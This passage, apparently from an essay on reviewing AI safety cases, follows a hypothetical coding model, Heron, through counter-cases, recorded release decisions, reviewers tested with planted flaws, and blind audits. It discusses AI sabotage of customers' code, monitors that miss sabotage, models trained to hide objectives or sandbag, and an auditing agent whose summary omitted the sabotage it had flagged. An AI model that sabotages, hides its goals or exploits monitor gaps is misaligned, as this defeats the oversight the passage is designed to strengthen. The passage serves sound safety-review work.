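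Meanwhile, two people spend a month writing a counter-case, arguing that Heron will sabotage its customers' code. One of them should come from outside the company and, if possible, one should sincerely doubt that Heron is safe. They can examine the model, its training data and the raw test records. They notice that none of the 3,000 tasks took longer than an hour, although the company plans to let customers leave Heron working for days. Nothing in the safety case shows that Heron's good behaviour on short tasks would continue on long ones.

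This step takes the most effort, as the four months of work on the DeepMind review showed. The DeepMind reviewers say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before doing more work. Heron's reviewers should therefore start by looking for undefined terms and missing documents, which might take only a day.

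### The meeting and the decision

The chair compares the five written judgments with the counter-case. Everyone accepts that the repaired monitor works. But the reviewers' estimates of the chance that Heron would commit sabotage on long tasks range from 2% to 30%, so the meeting is about this disagreement. The reviewers explain their reasons before hearing who gave which number.

A meeting that covers only disagreements can miss a false claim that everybody accepts. The chair therefore sends round a list of the points that all the reviewers accept, and anyone, including the people who wrote the counter-case, can ask to discuss one of them. A relevant fact that only one person knows also goes on the agenda, even if nobody disputes it.

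After the meeting, the responsible executive decides to release Heron to 200 customers, with a limit of one hour per task. The record names her and states the residual risk she accepts. The tests can't rule out sabotage in one task per 1,000, and the monitor may miss about one act in ten, so there could be one undetected act per 10,000 tasks. That figure assumes the monitor works as well on real sabotage as on planted examples. One reviewer still objects and explains why in half a page, and the executive has to answer in writing.

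The record also lists what would reopen the decision: a confirmed act of sabotage, a monthly test in which the monitor catches fewer than 90 of 100 planted acts, or a plan to allow longer tasks. Otherwise the approval expires after 90 days. The reviewers of DeepMind's case asked for such conditions, including a justified period of validity.

A condition for reopening should also specify what happens to the model in the meantime. In a system card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the higher risk rating it had adopted after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. This shows that a company can revise its rating of a risk it has already accepted, but a new rating doesn't protect anybody unless it changes how people use the model. If someone confirms sabotage by Heron, the company's engineers should cut off Heron's access to customers' code before holding the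 meeting.

The times in this table are rough guesses, except for the four months.

| Step | Support | Main cost | What is only a reasonable guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria fixed before results | Registered reports and heart trials | A few days, and some badly chosen criteria | That a team can choose the right measurements for a new kind of model |
| Safeguards checked in the running system | The Nimrod, the classifier gap and one experiment with AI reviewers | Several days of engineers' time per release | How many gaps the checks would find |
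| Separate written judgments | Experiments on estimates and group decisions | About a day per reviewer | That they help when nobody can look up the answer |
| Counter-case | Experiments on devil's advocacy, and the DeepMind review | Weeks of skilled work, or four months in DeepMind's case | That a month is long enough |
| Meeting confined to disagreements | Indirect, from research on facts that only one person knows | An hour or two, plus preparation | Nearly all of it |
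| Recorded decision | NASA's 2006 launch decision and the DeepMind review | A few hours, and dissents that could turn up in a lawsuit | That executives decide more carefully when they have to answer in writing |

### When teams go round the review

Teams in a hurry may avoid a slow review, as Google's launch engineers found. Gomez and colleagues also warn that auditing a model may not be feasible while developers are changing it rapidly. No study seems to have measured how often teams at AI companies bypass their safety reviews, but the objection is still serious.

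If a thorough review catches 80% of the unsafe releases submitted to it, but teams avoid it 30% of the time, it catches 56% overall. A lighter review that catches 60% and nobody avoids would catch more. The thorough review would do even worse if the teams with the most dangerous models were the most likely to avoid it.

Much of the work can happen well before release. Heron's team can agree on the criteria while the model is still in training, and the people writing the counter-case can start with an early version. The next version of Heron may need a full review only of what has changed. Small updates could skip the counter-case and the meeting, as long as the rule for what counts as small depends on something the team can't easily relabel, such as which systems the model can reach.

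Software can also enforce part of the review. OpenAI set up an alignment evaluation that could block Astra before staff used it internally, and a block like this is harder to ignore than a meeting. In some emergencies, a company will still have to act before a review is finished. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date, and the board should see how many there have been.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

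The lax board in the first section approved 90% of unsafe proposals, and the strict one approved 20%. An accident-free record hardly helps to tell them apart, and mock proposals would do it much faster. If each board reviewed five mock safety cases, each with a fatal flaw, the lax board would have about a 92% chance of approving at least four, and the strict board less than 1%.

Medical editors have used planted errors to test peer reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers at the British medical journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Short training courses made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later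 examined ten studies and concluded that training might slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

A reviewer who lists few flaws hasn't always failed. Times Higher Education published a letter from a scientist who had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ test. He had listed three fatal flaws, advised against publication and offered to give more detail if asked. One fatal flaw is also enough to stop a release, so a test of a safety review should record the verdict as well as the number of flaws found. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting the BMJ papers had also found fewer errors than those who did.

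AI systems now do better on some tests of this kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't help, so the gain came from combining different systems. Litvak didn't measure false-positive rates, but Zubeldia and colleagues included clean copies of their papers and found rates below 10% for most systems. The choice of AI model had the largest effect on detection. Detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points between three leading models given the same prompt.

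Heron's developer could take an old safety case and have someone outside the review plant ten flaws in it. One might be a test result from the wrong version of the model, and another might be the removal of a sentence about a platform without a monitor. Some reviewers should get an unaltered copy, so that reviewers can't score well just by objecting to everything. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when, and somebody must reveal the test before anyone acts on the result.

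If the reviewers find three of the ten flaws, the best estimate of their detection rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Reviewers with a true rate of 7% would find three or more flaws about one time in 40, roughly as often as reviewers with a true rate of 65% would find three or fewer. Finding 30 of 100 would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%. A developer could reach 100 by planting ten flaws in each of ten reviews, but the result would be an average over a period in which the reviewers may have changed.

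Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. AI models found nearly all the flaws in Litvak's first set, so he had to delete information from the papers as well as insert mistakes.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A blind audit tests whether people can find a problem in a model itself. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it when questioned, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that those three had access to the model's weights and some of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite extensive efforts.

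This evidence for giving counter-case writers good access is encouraging but thin. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without it. By the same calculation as for the planted flaws, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

AI agents can repeat the exercise without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone solved the same problem 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on 56 models with planted behaviours. Average success ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models, so a good score on one kind of planted problem may be a poor guide to performance on another.

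Human auditors have done worse in harder games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners couldn't reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones. At first the auditors suspected all the harmless models, which is another reason to include clean cases in a test.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human auditor working with an AI agent had two hours to classify five models, and correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models. The agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left that evidence out when it summarised thousands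 of them. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious conversations. Columbia's managers also received a summary that left out important evidence, so Heron's reviewers should read some of the raw records.

These saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the test shows only that the audit can catch an obvious problem. Blind audits also don't test whether a finding reaches the executive or whether she holds the release because of it, so a developer should check both.

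### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Planted flaws measure how good reviewers are, but a board also wants to know how many real flaws remain in the safety case it is reading. Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, the 10 they found must be half of the total:

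$$N=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together they found $12+10-6=16$ different flaws, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be in the mid-twenties by chance. The reviewers have to write their lists before they talk to each other, because comparing notes would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Shared blind spots have the same effect even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose the safety case contains ten more flaws that neither reviewer can notice. The estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30, and 14 flaws remain. The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions. Reviewers with different backgrounds may share fewer blind spots, but they can all miss something that isn't on the page. Heron's reviewers should therefore also work from a separate list of what a safety case has to contain.
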